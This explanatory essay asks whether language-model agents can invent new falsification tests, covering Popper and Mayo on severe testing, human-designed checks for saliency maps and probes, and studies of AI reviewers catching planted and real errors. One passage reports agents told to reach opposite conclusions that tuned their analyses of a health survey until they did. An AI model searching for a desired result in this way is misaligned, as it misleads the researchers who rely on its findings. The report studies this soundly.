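# Can language-model agents invent new falsification tests for research claims?

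## What is a falsification test, and what would make one new?

A falsification test is a procedure that a claim would probably fail if it were false, and failing it would count against the claim. Scientists run such tests on their own results and on one another's. For example, a chemist might repeat a reaction without the supposed catalyst, or a psychologist might give half the volunteers a sham treatment. In the past few years, researchers have begun to hand parts of this work to language-model agents. A language-model agent is a language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT) that runs in a loop with tools, so it can search, write and run code, and act on the results. Some agents serve as AI reviewers, which read a paper and write criticisms of it. Others make up AI scientist systems, which form a hypothesis, run experiments and write up the results.

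Inventing a falsification test means producing a new procedure whose result could count against the claim. Whether agents can do this is a narrower question than whether they make good critics. An agent may find an error, such as a wrong sign in an equation, through a routine check of the algebra. It may also raise an objection that every human reviewer missed without offering a procedure that could settle it.

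Most falsification tests start from a failure hypothesis, a specific account of how a reported result could arise even though the claim drawn from it is false. Suppose a company claims that its drug shortens colds, and its evidence is that patients on the drug recovered five days after seeing a doctor, while other patients took seven. A sceptic suggests that the patients on the drug went to the doctor later, when less of the cold was left. To test this, one could count the days from the first symptom instead. If the sceptic is right, the difference should disappear.

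### Risk and severity

The philosopher Karl Popper gave the best-known form of the demand that a claim risk refutation. In *Science: Conjectures and Refutations*, Popper (1957) recalled his growing unease in 1919 with the theories of Marx, Freud and Alfred Adler, which seemed to fit whatever happened. Adler's psychology could attribute both one man's drowning of a child and another man's death in saving the child to feelings of inferiority. Einstein's theory of gravitation, by contrast, implied that stars close to the sun would appear slightly out of place, which photographs taken during an eclipse could have refuted by showing no shift. Popper concluded that confirmations count only when they come from risky predictions, and that a genuine test of a theory is an attempt to refute it.

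In practice, a failed test rarely settles at once whether a theory is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* notes that Popper never considered a single conflicting observation enough, since instruments err and every test takes some background knowledge for granted. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains that scientists may also keep the theory and change an auxiliary hypothesis, one of the side assumptions that connect the theory to the observation. Popper objected when they did this only to save the theory. This matters for anyone proposing a new test, because its side assumptions have had little scrutiny.

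Popper left open how to tell a hard test from a soft one, a question the philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo has worked on for decades. Mayo (2025), in *Severe Testing*, states the severity requirement: data are evidence for a hypothesis H only to the extent that H has passed a test that probably would have found H false, or flawed in a specific way, if it were. H must agree with the data, and there must be a high probability that H would not have passed so well if it were false. Severity is that probability. Mayo's *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing* (2018) uses the term "Bad Evidence, No Test" for cases where nobody did anything to rule out the flaws.

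A hypothesis can beat one rival without passing a severe test. In Mayo's example, a single white swan refutes the hypothesis that all swans are black, so the hypothesis that 90% of swans are white has an infinite likelihood advantage over it. But that one swan does almost nothing to rule out that 30% or 60% of swans are white. Similarly, a test that eliminates one failure hypothesis does not rule out the others.

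Some Bayesian statisticians reject the severity requirement. Mayo's opponents in the paper, van Dongen, Sprenger and Wagenmakers, hold that once the data are in, the evidence depends on how probable those data are under each competing hypothesis, not on how severe the test was. This disagreement matters less for designing tests than it seems to. If a claim would pass a test about as easily when false as when true, severity is low and the ratio of those probabilities is close to one, so both sides would call the test worthless. They disagree about searching, where someone tries many analyses and reports the one that worked.

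Agents make it easy to search for an analysis that gives a desired result. In *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, Fa and Culjak (2026) gave two agents the same American health survey and opposite instructions. Both agents had to use defensible methods, but they could vary the weighting, the sample and the variables they adjusted for. The agent told to link vitamin D to less depression found that scores on a depression questionnaire were 0.045 points lower for every additional 10 nmol/L of vitamin D in the blood (p = 0.0006). The agent told to find no link found no significant one, with an estimate of +0.005 points per 10 nmol/L (95% interval −0.050 to +0.060).

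Neither claim passed a severe test. An agent that keeps adjusting its analysis until an association appears may well find one whether or not it exists. The null result is also weak evidence, because an effect the size of the first agent's estimate would have reached significance in the second analysis only about one time in three. That estimate, −0.0045 per nmol/L in matching units, lies inside the second agent's interval.

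### Four grades of criticism

Criticisms of a research claim differ in how much they demand of the critic. Four grades cover most of what reviewers and agents produce:

1. A generic objection would fit most papers in a field. Requests for more baselines or a larger sample belong here.
2. An established check is a test already described in the literature, which people apply by routine.
3. A claim-specific test uses known parts, but its designer builds it around a failure hypothesis particular to one claim.
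4. A new kind of test has a procedure, and not only a target, that was absent from the earlier literature.

A hypothetical example shows the differences. Researchers write 10,000 short statements about 500 subjects (cities, animals, chemical elements), half of them true. They feed each statement to a language model and record its activations, the numbers it computes on the way to its output. They train a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property from activations, to tell the true statements from the false ones. On held-out statements about the same subjects, the probe is right 92% of the time. The researchers claim that it reads "truth" from the model's activations.

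A first reviewer asks for more models, and the researchers test three more, with results between 91% and 93%. We would expect these results if the probes read truth, but also if something in the statements reveals the answer, because all the models saw the same statements. The added test therefore has almost no severity, though it takes a week of computing.

A second reviewer asks for a random-label control. The researchers toss a coin for each of the 500 subjects and give every statement about that subject the resulting label, regardless of whether the statement is true. They train the same kind of probe on these labels, and it reaches 85% on held-out statements. If they had tossed a coin for each statement separately, the training labels would not have helped the probe predict the held-out ones, and it would have scored about 50%. So the probe can learn which label goes with each subject.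 If the researchers wrote mostly true statements about some subjects, such as copper, and mostly false ones about others, such as Lisbon, this kind of learning could account for much of the 92%. The control does not establish that it does, but it removes most of the support that the 92% gave to the claim and leaves open what the probe actually uses.

A third reviewer reads the statements. Nearly all the false ones contain the word "not", because the researchers produced them by negating true ones (for example, "Copper is not a metal"). The presence or absence of "not" gives the right answer for 97% of the data. The failure hypothesis is that the probe detects negation. To test it, the reviewer builds a new dataset of 1,000 statements about unfamiliar subjects, in which "not" no longer predicts whether a statement is false. The dataset has four groups of 250 statements: true with "not" (such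 as "Zinc is not a gas"), false with "not", true without it, and false without it. A probe that detects truth should score near 92% in all four groups. A pure negation detector should score 100% on false statements with "not" and true statements without it, and 0% on the other two groups, for a total of 50%.

Suppose the probe scores 94% where they agree and 22% where they disagree, or 58% overall. The claim about this probe has then failed. The same two figures also reproduce the original result, since 0.97 × 94 + 0.03 × 22 is about 92. The control showed that the probe could have memorised subjects, but memorisation is hardly needed to explain that result. The model may still represent truth somewhere, and a probe trained on better statements might find it.

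The third reviewer's procedure was not new, since experimenters routinely separate a cue from the property of interest. Only the suspicion about the word "not" was specific to this claim.

The second reviewer's test would have earned the top grade in 2018, before anyone had published a control for probes that assigns one random label to each recurring item. The same coin tosses and the same 85% would then have been a new kind of test, but by 2026 they are routine. A test's grade therefore depends on when it is proposed. The grade also does not measure usefulness, since in the invented case the claim-specific test weakened the claim more than the control did.

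### Two tests that people invented

The first real example concerns saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a neural network's decision. People had judged these maps largely by eye. If the network classified an image as a bird and the map highlighted the bird, the map seemed right. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, suspected that some methods responded to the image and hardly at all to the network. Their parameter-randomisation test replaces the network's learned weights with random ones and draws the map again. If the map depends on what the network learned, it should change a great deal.

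They ran the test on several networks, including Inception v3, a widely used image classifier whose weights they destroyed in 17 steps, starting from the output layer. Maps from two methods, plain gradients and GradCAM, changed as they should. Maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM stayed the same no matter how many of the weights were destroyed. In the paper's side-by-side comparison, these unchanged maps look strikingly similar to the output of an edge detector, a classical tool that marks sharp transitions in an image without using a trained model.

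Other methods gave mixed results, which show why judging the maps by eye was a bad test. With integrated gradients, the outline of the bird remained visible after many blocks of weights had been randomized, but the signs of the values, which separate evidence for a label from evidence against it, lost all correlation with the original almost immediately.

Adebayo and colleagues say they derived the idea from the randomisation test in statistics, which involves shuffling the labels on the data many times and counting how often chance alone gives a result as strong as the real one. They add a companion test that retrains the network on shuffled labels, and credit it to Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. Zhang and colleagues had trained image networks on random labels. The networks reached 100% accuracy on the training images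 but only about 10% on new images, which is chance level for ten classes. The experiment was aimed at the theory of why networks generalise and did not involve saliency maps.

Even the flaw was already partly known. Adebayo and colleagues cite a theoretical analysis by Nie, Zhang and Patel, which had found that Guided Backpropagation partly reconstructs its input, including in networks with random weights. The 2018 paper added a procedure that anyone could run on any explanation method.

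A year later, Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced control tasks for probes in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. These tasks are the basis for the 85% in the invented case. Probes had been scoring above 97% at reading parts of speech (noun, verb and so on) from the activations of ELMo, a language model. Hewitt and Liang asked whether ELMo encoded grammar or the probe had simply learned which words are nouns. They gave each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags at random, the same wherever the word occurred, and trained probes to predict it. The random tags carry no grammar, so a probe can succeed only by recognising words and memorising their tags. They called the difference between the real score and the control score selectivity.

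A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% on real parts of speech and 92.8% on random tags, a selectivity of 4.5 points. A linear probe scored 97.2% and 71.2%, a selectivity of 26 points. Accuracy on real parts of speech alone barely distinguishes the two probes. On a harder task, predicting which word in a sentence another word depends on, the probe with one hidden layer scored slightly higher on the random version (93.0%) than on the real one (92.3%).

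The control also cast doubt on the finding, reported in several studies, that ELMo's first layer is better than its second for predicting parts of speech. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe was also more accurate on the first layer (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). One explanation is that the probe is more accurate on the first layer only because that layer makes individual words easier to identify.

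This test also builds on earlier work. Hewitt and Liang discuss Zhang and colleagues' random labels, and name a 2018 paper by Kelly Zhang and Samuel Bowman as the closest precedent. That paper compared trained language models with untrained ones and studied how much probes memorise. Hewitt and Liang gave each word one fixed random label instead of drawing a new label for every example. This matters because labels drawn anew for every example leave held-out accuracy at chance, so they cannot be used to measure how much of a probe's held-out score comes from memory.

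Both tests later proved to depend on side assumptions, as Popper's argument would lead one to expect. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the result of the weight-randomising test depends on the images used. Guided Backpropagation passed on purpose-built images with two objects, only one of which determined the label. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that scored 74.48% on a control task, less than 20 points below its score on the real task. That gap would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, but other evidence in the paper pointed to the opposite conclusion. The paper also questions the assumption that a representation can hold no information about random labels. An original and influential test can therefore still give a wrong verdict in some cases, so novelty alone is a poor basis for rewarding an agent.

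Meanwhile, both had become established checks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of AI models, presents control tasks and selectivity as standard methods. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends a family of comparisons with randomised networks and shuffled labels, several of which need at most one extra run of the model.

Researchers can adapt an established check to test a specific claim. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which internal states from a model's written reasoning will recover the right answer when patched into another run. Early positions in the reasoning recover it more often than late ones, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. The paper therefore uses a control that gives each position a fixed random label,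 as Hewitt and Liang did for each word. A second control shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes at the layers of interest beat the second control, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for another, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

### The charge of mere recombination

A test can be new even if it recombines old ideas, as both human tests did. Each took random labels or random weights from earlier work and applied them to something else. If an agent's tests didn't count as inventions because language models only recombine their training text, as people often complain, the two human tests wouldn't count either.

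Theories of human creativity treat combination as creative in its own right. An essay published by IAI, the Institute of Art and Ideas, lists it as one of three ways in which creative ideas arise, alongside exploring an existing style of thought and transforming it. The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden, quoted in The Marginalian (2026), says that a truly novel combination requires a rich store of knowledge and many different ways of moving around in it. Language models plainly have the knowledge, but whether agents can move around in it well enough is an empirical question.

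A stronger version of the complaint is that an agent can combine known techniques without inventing a test. Known techniques can be paired in an enormous number of ways, and nearly all the pairings test nothing, because the claim would pass whether true or false. Adebayo and colleagues suspected that the maps were tracking the image, and chose the manipulation that would expose this. Listing fifty pairings is not equivalent, even if one happens to be good. An agent does what these researchers did if it identifies how a claim might be wrong and then chooses a test the claim would fail if it were wrong in that way, wherever the techniques came from.

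That leaves the distance between a test and what existed before it, which one can describe part by part. Against their common ancestor the two inventions look like this:

| | Zhang and colleagues | Adebayo and colleagues, weight test | Hewitt and Liang |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the procedure randomises | Labels, separately for each image | The network's weights | Labels, once for each word |
| What it measures | Accuracy on training images and on new ones | Similarity of two saliency maps | Gap between real and control accuracy |
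| What a bad outcome counts against | Standard theories of why networks generalise | The claim that a map explains the network | The claim that a high score reveals grammar in the model |

In both cases the manipulation, the measurement and the target all changed. The position control in the 2026 paper is much closer to its source, because it keeps Hewitt and Liang's procedure and changes what the labels attach to. Deciding whether a test is claim-specific or a new kind of test will sometimes be a matter of judgement, and a description of what changed is more informative than the classification.

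How new a test is also depends on whose knowledge it is compared with. The University of Sussex's *P-creativity v. H-creativity* sets out Boden's distinction between ideas that are new in history and ideas that are new to the mind that produced them. A test proposed by an agent may be new to the agent, to the researchers who made the claim, or to the field. A biologist who has never heard of control tasks may learn of them from an agent, and the suggestion could save the paper even though the field has had the test since 2019. An agent might also work out for itself a test that a laboratory published after the agent's training ended. The field would gain nothing, but this would be good evidence that the agent can invent tests. Telling these cases apart requires knowing what the agent had read and what the literature contained.

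The borders of "the field" are also uncertain. In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found what looked like meaningful brain activity using the standard analysis of the time. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies the same idea to language models. It runs standard analyses on a network with random weights, which has learned nothing, and finds apparent traces of whether a film review is positive or negative. A neuroscientist would recognise the procedure. Someone who had read only the literature on language models might have called it new, although researchers in that field had also used random networks as baselines for years.

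## How well do agents run the checks that researchers already know?

The newest models run known checks very well if someone has decided in advance which errors count. Most of the evidence comes from seeded errors, which experimenters put into a paper on purpose to see whether a reviewer finds them. Because the experimenters know which errors they planted, they can calculate what share a reviewer catches. They can't do this with an ordinary paper because nobody knows how many errors it contains.

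### Fourteen errors in clinical trials

*Keep calm and carry on*, a critique of peer review, describes a well-known 2008 experiment of this kind that involved only people. The experimenters added nine major and five minor errors to three articles already accepted for publication, then sent them to more than 600 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a medical journal. On average, a reviewer spotted about three of the nine major errors.

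In an October 2026 preprint, *Large language models detect methodological errors that human peer review misses in clinical trials*, a team led by Ruslan Rust of the University of Southern California had 15 language models review the same papers. According to Geekweek, a Polish technology site, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, found 96% of the planted errors, while the human reviewers in 2008 found 27%. The weakest model found more than half. The models' average review times ranged from 1.4 to 16.3 minutes.

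The models might have seen the old papers in training, so Rust's team planted the same 14 types of error in 58 trials published in 2026, most of them after the models' training had ended, and gave the models no internet access. Opus 5.5 found 99% of the errors. A Russian news report on the preprint, *Большие языковые модели лучше людей обнаружили методологические ошибки в клинических исследованиях* (Гоменюк, 2026), adds that two other models, Fable 5 and Opus 5, scored the reviews against a fixed answer key, with the reviewers' identities hidden. Both judges come from the same company as the top scorer, Opus 5.5, which probably matters little because OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored 94%.

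The comparison with people is less reliable. Nobody asked the 2008 reviewers to list every error, and many may have stopped once they had found enough to reject the paper. They found about three major errors each on average, so they clearly did not all stop at the first, but it is unknown how many they would have found if asked for a full list. Nihar Shah, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University whom Geekweek quotes from *Science*, called the gap somewhat unfair because a language model will not stop looking. His objection concerns the size of the gap and does not affect the 96% figure. The models also had the benefit of later guidelines on how to run trials, some of which were not in general use in 2008.

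When Opus 5.5 finds none of these 14 types of error in a trial report, the report has survived what Mayo would call a fairly severe test of the narrow hypothesis that it is free of them. A flag is weaker evidence, because the models also reported flaws in 14–29% of cases where nobody had planted any. If one trial in ten had a certain flaw, and a model flagged 96% of the flawed trials and 20% of the sound ones, only about a third of its flags would be right. The real share could be higher, since some of the flags on unaltered papers may have been justified. The models' most common complaint about the unaltered papers, including some from leading medical journals, was that the conclusions went further than the results.

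Models also detect known errors well in economics, though this ability is recent. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, compiled a codebook of the errors that a study of a policy's effects can contain, and measured what share of them various models detected. The first models trained to reason at length found about 30% in early 2025, and one model found 99% in July 2026. Models still detect a smaller share when a paper contains several errors, and their confidence scores are too unreliable for deciding when a person can skip the check.

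### Telling the reviewer what to look for

Much of agents' performance on these checks depends on their instructions. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 30 recent preprints, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. The errors concerned citations, numbers, mathematics or "general issues" such as contradictions between sections, and ranged from subtle to blatant. One subtle numerical error changed an upper bound from 0.34 to 0.35 in the abstract but not in the body, while a blatant one changed the number of galaxies studied from 14 to 140.

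They ran three models with three sets of instructions. The shortest was a single sentence asking for a referee report. The next, 471 words long, named the four types of error and gave a brief example of each. The longest ran to almost 6,000 words and explained in detail how to look. They gave the same instructions to Claude Code, a coding agent that could run programs and download papers. It used Claude Opus 4.7, one of the three models, so the two can be compared directly. The table gives the percentage of planted errors that each system found in the machine-learning papers:

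| System | One sentence | Types of error named | Full instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.1 | 48.9 | 51.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 43.9 | 65.9 | 72.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 63.9 | 76.1 | 81.1 |
| Claude Code | 34.4 | 66.7 | 73.3 |

Just naming the types of error produced most of the improvement. These models are older than the best ones in Rust's study, so the percentages are out of date, and newer models may need less help.

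Records of the astrophysics runs show that when Claude Code was given only the one-sentence request, it read the paper and wrote its report without running any code. It found 42% of the numerical errors. With the full instructions, it wrote 21 scripts of several lines each and found 91%, so it had already been able to check the arithmetic when it got the shorter request. It still never downloaded a cited paper, and it caught only 27% of the citation errors. Skepthical, a reviewer that Zubeldia and colleagues built, caught 47%. Its scaffold (the prompts, tools and control code around the models) makes it fetch and read the cited papers.

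The result shows that agents do not reliably use the checks available to them, but it does not show what they would do if someone asked for a new one. An agent that needs a person to suggest checking the numbers seems unlikely to invent a check. However, the one-sentence request was for a referee report, and human referees seldom recalculate a paper's figures either.

Naming the types of error also had a cost. On unaltered astrophysics papers, it raised the share of the three models' flags that were clearly false from between 1% and 9% to between 17% and 27%. With the full instructions the share fell back to between 3% and 6%. Complaints about mathematics were the least reliable. Across the stronger systems, 30% of them were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning, compared with 3% of complaints about general issues. (These are shares of the flags, so they are not comparable with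 the 14–29% in Rust's study.)

Oddly, among general issues in the machine-learning papers, the stronger systems found 71% of the subtle errors, such as typos, but only 45% of those at the next level up. That level included sentences citing evidence that appears nowhere else in the paper, such as unreported "preliminary checks". Noticing such a sentence takes no new test, but it does require asking what evidence supports a claim.

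### From planted errors to real ones

Errors planted by a model may be easier to find than errors researchers make by accident. Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) tested the same AI reviewer on both kinds in *Beyond Imitation*. They first planted 1,164 contradictions in copies of 257 papers from AI conferences. To grade the contradictions by seriousness, they had a model map which statements in each paper supported which. Contradicting a main claim counted as most serious, and a contradiction several steps away from one, such as a changed setting in an experiment, counted as less serious.

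Their reviewer reads a paper three times before it writes its report. They ran it four times on each paper and counted a contradiction as found if any of the four reports mentioned it. By that measure, it caught more than 70% of the most serious contradictions. Some of these were easy to spot. One paper reported that an image-recognition model could defend itself against manipulated pictures without outside help. The planted sentence stated the opposite, but the rest of the paper still described the defence.

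They then used 211 papers that researchers had withdrawn from a preprint server because of an error. For only 16% of the papers, the reviewer identified the problem described in the withdrawal notice, or 26% if a similar problem counted as a match. The three other AI reviewers they tested did worse, with at most 18% on the looser count.

The papers' subject matter and the strict scoring explain some of the drop from planted to real errors. Most of the withdrawn papers were in theoretical mathematics and physics, but the reviewer was designed for machine learning. One withdrawal notice cited only "a flaw in Lemma 9", and the review had questioned the algorithm in that lemma, but the stricter scoring rule did not count this. Still, *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* also reported poor results on real errors. It collected 91 errors that had led to corrections or retractions of 83 published papers,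 and no model found more than about 21% of them. That was in 2025, and Teo and colleagues' reviewer runs on a model from the same year. Scores on planted errors have risen fast, so today's models would probably do a good deal better, though how much better is unclear.

### What an answer key leaves out

In all the studies with planted errors, researchers listed the types of error in advance. Rust's team took theirs from the 2008 experiment, and Zubeldia and colleagues made a grid of error types and severities. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott state that they measure detection under a given classification of errors. A perfect score would therefore show that a model can apply every established check on the list. Гоменюк compares the models to the spelling checker in a word processor. The comparison fits in one respect, since a spelling checker can be flawless without adding a word to its dictionary.

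The lists also favour errors that are visible in the text. A wrong total conflicts with the column above it, and a reversed conclusion conflicts with the results section. Many failure hypotheses describe problems that create no such conflict. In the invented case of the probe that detected the word "not", the researchers could have reported every number correctly and kept all the sections consistent. Zubeldia and colleagues planted no errors of this kind. They excluded missing controls and inadequate experiments because such criticisms generally have no clear right answer.

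In Zubeldia and colleagues' data, model judges agreed much more when they had an answer key. Correlations between verdicts were 0.90 to 0.93 when three models judged whether a review had found a planted error, but only 0.32 to 0.58 when three models judged whether a complaint about an unaltered paper was justified. An original suspicion would belong to the second group. It might not reach the judges at all, because the researchers passed on only definite claims of error and filtered out points open to interpretation.

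A high score also doesn't rule out invention, because a reviewer gets credit for finding an error regardless of the method. If one of Claude Code's 21 scripts had tested an equation in a new way, it would have earned the same credit as a routine recalculation.

### Checks on published papers

Researchers have also used these tools on papers without planted errors. Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) used a language model to count errors in published AI papers in *To Err Is Human*. Qazinform's *AI uncovers decades-old mistakes in scientific papers* reports that the average number of objective errors, such as mistakes in formulas, calculations and figures, rose from 3.8 per paper at the NeurIPS conference in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025. Longer papers with more formulas could account for some of the rise. The count also does not measure how many conclusions were wrong, because a paper's conclusions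 can still be right despite a misprinted formula if the program behind them used the correct one.

Some researchers now run such checks before they submit. Qazinform also describes a survey of 733 researchers who submitted papers to ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference. In the survey, 35% said that Google's Paper Assistant Tool had identified errors in their manuscripts, and 31% said that its feedback had led them to run additional experiments. The 31% figure is more relevant here because an experiment can provide evidence against a claim, which a corrected formula usually cannot. But it covers both experiments that answer a generic objection and tests of a specific failure hypothesis.

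SAI Labs had agents try to reproduce the results of the 168 papers chosen for oral presentation at ICML 2026. The agents extracted each paper's main claims, downloaded its supporting materials, reran experiments where they could, and compared the results with the published ones. Among the 92 papers with at least five testable claims, the agents reproduced more than two claims in only 34, and more than 80% of the claims in only eight.

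These numbers do not show that most of the claims are false. A rerun can also fail because the authors left out a file, the experiment needs more computing power than the agent has, or the agent set something up wrongly. If sound claims often fail for such reasons, a failure is only weak evidence against a claim. Researchers could measure how often this happens by having the agents rerun experiments that other laboratories have already repeated successfully.

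A successful rerun shows that the original procedure gives the same result again, which is evidence against invented numbers, copying mistakes and lucky accidents, but it cannot reveal a fault in the procedure itself. An agent that reran the probe experiment with the original statements would get the original score again. Scoring the probe on new statements would take little extra work once the code was running, but the agent would first need a reason to write them.

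## Do AI reviewers raise objections that human reviewers do not?

A new check usually starts as an objection, and AI reviewers raise correct objections that the human reviewers of the same paper left out. In a comparison of 82 papers, about a fifth of the AI reviewers' criticisms were correct and absent from the human reviews. However, the best of these objections apply known checks, and AI reviewers repeat one another more than human reviewers do.

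*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) compares AI and human reviews of papers from *Nature* and its sister journals, mostly *Nature Communications*. The human reviews and original manuscript were public for every paper chosen. Three AI reviewers, built on GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, read the same manuscripts. They could search the web, read the authors' code and run programs, and each could make at most five criticisms.

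The researchers also split the human reviews into single criticisms. Forty-five scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of papers in their own fields. They judged whether each criticism was correct, whether a correct one was significant, and whether the reviewer had given enough evidence for it. GPT-5.2's criticisms earned the top rating on all three counts 60.0% of the time, compared with 48.2% for the human reviewer the scientists considered best on each paper. The AI reviewers were wrong more often than the best human reviewers (82–86% correct, against 92%), but their correct criticisms tended to be more significant. The AI reviewers were instructed to raise only major issues, while the human reviewers could also raise minor ones.

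### When two criticisms count as the same

To decide whether a human reviewer had already made a point, Kim and colleagues divided each criticism into its target, its substance and its evidence. They counted two criticisms as a match if the target and substance agreed, even if the evidence differed. Suppose two reviewers both complain about Figure 2, one because it lacks error bars and the other because the colours are hard to tell apart. Their criticisms share a target but differ in substance, so they don't match. If both reviewers complain about the error bars but quote different sentences in support, their criticisms match.

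This meant comparing more than 65,000 pairs, so they used a language model, GPT-5.4, to do the matching. On 164 pairs with known answers, the model found 87% of the true matches and wrongly matched 3% of the other pairs.

By this rule, 26% of the AI reviewers' criticisms had no counterpart in any human review. The scientists rated 81.8% of these as correct, about the same as for criticisms that humans had also made (84.4%). Among the correct criticisms, they rated 57.6% of the AI-only ones as highly significant, compared with 63.5% of the shared ones. Roughly one in eight of all AI criticisms was missing from the human reviews and received the top rating on all three counts.

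The 26% figure is imprecise. Each AI criticism could match any of about two dozen human ones, so even a 3% false-match rate per pair would give many AI criticisms a false counterpart. Kim and colleagues corrected for this, but they had to estimate the rate from three mistakes in 94 pairs. Their 95% interval runs from 16% to 35%.

Human reviewers also raised many criticisms that the AI reviewers did not. Together, the three AI reviewers commented on 83% of the targets in the human reviews but made only 46% of the same criticisms. Part of the shortfall is due to the length of the human reviews, which averaged almost nine criticisms each. AI reviewers seem to look at the same parts of a paper as people do but often find different faults there. The fault matters more than its location when designing a test, because two reviewers who distrust the same graph would run different tests if one suspected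 a broken instrument and the other suspected that the authors had dropped inconvenient data.

### From an objection to a test

One AI reviewer in the study backed its objection with a small experiment. The paper under review offered a faster way to simulate how molecules move. The method takes solutions already computed for some arrangements of the atoms, called training states, and mixes them to estimate the solution for a new arrangement. To find the right mixture, the program solves a generalised eigenvalue problem:

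H c = E S c

Here H is a matrix of energies, E is the energy to be found, c is the list of mixing weights, and S contains the overlaps between the training states. If two states are almost identical, S is nearly singular, so the equation hardly determines how to divide the weight between them. For two states with overlap s, the eigenvalues of S are 1 + s and 1 − s. Their ratio is 3 when s is 0.5 and 1,999 when s is 0.999, and rounding errors can grow by roughly that factor.

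The AI reviewer saw that the authors' code passed S to a standard routine without checking it first. The reviewer ran the routine on a singular matrix, and the routine stopped with an error. The reviewer then argued that the method could fail unpredictably in long simulations, because the program keeps adding training states and some of them will be similar.

Trying a solver on a degenerate matrix is an established check in numerical computing, and the reviewer chose a good target for it, a weakness that follows from how this method works. But the experiment was a very weak test of the published results. The routine's documentation warns of this error, so the call would have failed on a singular matrix whether or not the authors' simulations ever came near one. A better test would track the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue of S throughout those simulations. A ratio that stayed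 low would support the published results, and a huge one would cast doubt on them. The reviewer asked the authors to report this ratio but ran the easier test itself. Its instructions were to try the authors' code but avoid runs that needed a lot of computation.

In other cases, AI reviewers only had to read the code to find a problem. A paper on a wireless health-monitoring patch reported vibrations at frequencies up to 400 Hz, which requires at least 800 measurements a second. The reviewer built on Gemini found that the program paused for half a second in every cycle, which allows only about two measurements a second. The scientist who rated this criticism wrote that a human reviewer would not have opened the code, and that the paper's core data were wrong if this was the code the authors had used. The scientist also found a comment in which the authors explained that the delay kept the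 port from clogging, and suspected that they had taken the measurements through a wire.

The agent had found a contradiction, and the scientist supplied the failure hypothesis. Something similar happened with a paper on deaths from extreme temperatures during the pandemic. Claude Opus 4.5 objected that a statistical test compared only about a dozen heatwaves in one period with ten in another. The scientist found this useful and added a more specific problem, that the authors had treated regions hit by the same heatwave as independent observations, which the test does not allow.

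The same Gemini-based reviewer came closer to proposing a claim-specific test when it reviewed a paper about NequIP, a program that predicts the forces between atoms. The authors claimed that NequIP needed far less training data than an older program, DeepMD, because it did better with 133 training examples than DeepMD did with 133,500. The reviewer pointed out that nobody had trained DeepMD on the same 133 examples. If DeepMD did almost as well with those examples as with the full set, it would not have needed the extra data either, and NequIP's advantage would have to come from something other than needing less data. This test could count against the authors' claim, and it uses only standard methods.

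### Missing from the reviews, or new to the field?

An objection that three reviewers left out may still be familiar to everyone in their field. In Kim and colleagues' data, only 26% of one person's criticisms had a counterpart in another person's review. If each reviewer independently had a one-in-four chance of raising some well-known objection, three reviewers would all leave it out 42% of the time. Some of the papers had fewer than three human reviews, which makes omissions even more likely.

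The AI reviewers also had the advantage of hindsight, because they wrote their reviews in December 2025, when some of the manuscripts were years old. The researchers had blocked the publishers' websites to keep the agents from finding the published reviews, but the agents could still find later research. Claude Opus 4.5 used an analysis that appeared in 2024 to criticise a 2022 manuscript. The objection was therefore already in print, though no human reviewer could have made it in 2022. The scientist marked it as incorrect because the result had been good for its time.

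Surveys have a similar limitation, because they measure what is new to the respondent. The largest one accompanied the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), where the organisers gave each of 22,977 papers one clearly labelled AI review in addition to the human ones (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026, *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*). Authors and programme committee members filled in 5,834 questionnaires about individual reviews, with answers from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). AI reviews scored 0.61 higher than human ones on raising points the respondent had not considered. This was their second-largest advantage, after finding technical errors (0.67).

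Some of that advantage may come from who answered the questionnaires. Authors completed about 65% of those on human reviews but only 29% of those on AI reviews. If authors rate reviews more harshly than committee members do, they would have pulled down the average for human reviews. The preference for AI reviews was weaker among committee members. The questionnaire was also voluntary.

Answers to the questions about AI reviews alone were more mixed. Among committee members, 47% agreed that the AI review had found concerns a human reviewer would have struggled to catch, and 21% disagreed. But 49% agreed that it had overlooked points a person would probably have caught, and 14% disagreed. Authors were split on whether the AI review raised important points that the human reviewers had omitted (34% agreed and 38% disagreed). Only 14% of committee members said the AI review had changed their assessment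 of the paper, so many of the additional points were probably minor or did not affect the decision.

### How often AI reviewers repeat one another

If AI reviewers tend to make the same criticisms, each additional reviewer contributes fewer new ones. Kim and colleagues compared every criticism in one review with every criticism in another review of the same paper. About 21% of the pairs of criticisms matched when two different AI models had written the reviews, and about 3% when two people had.

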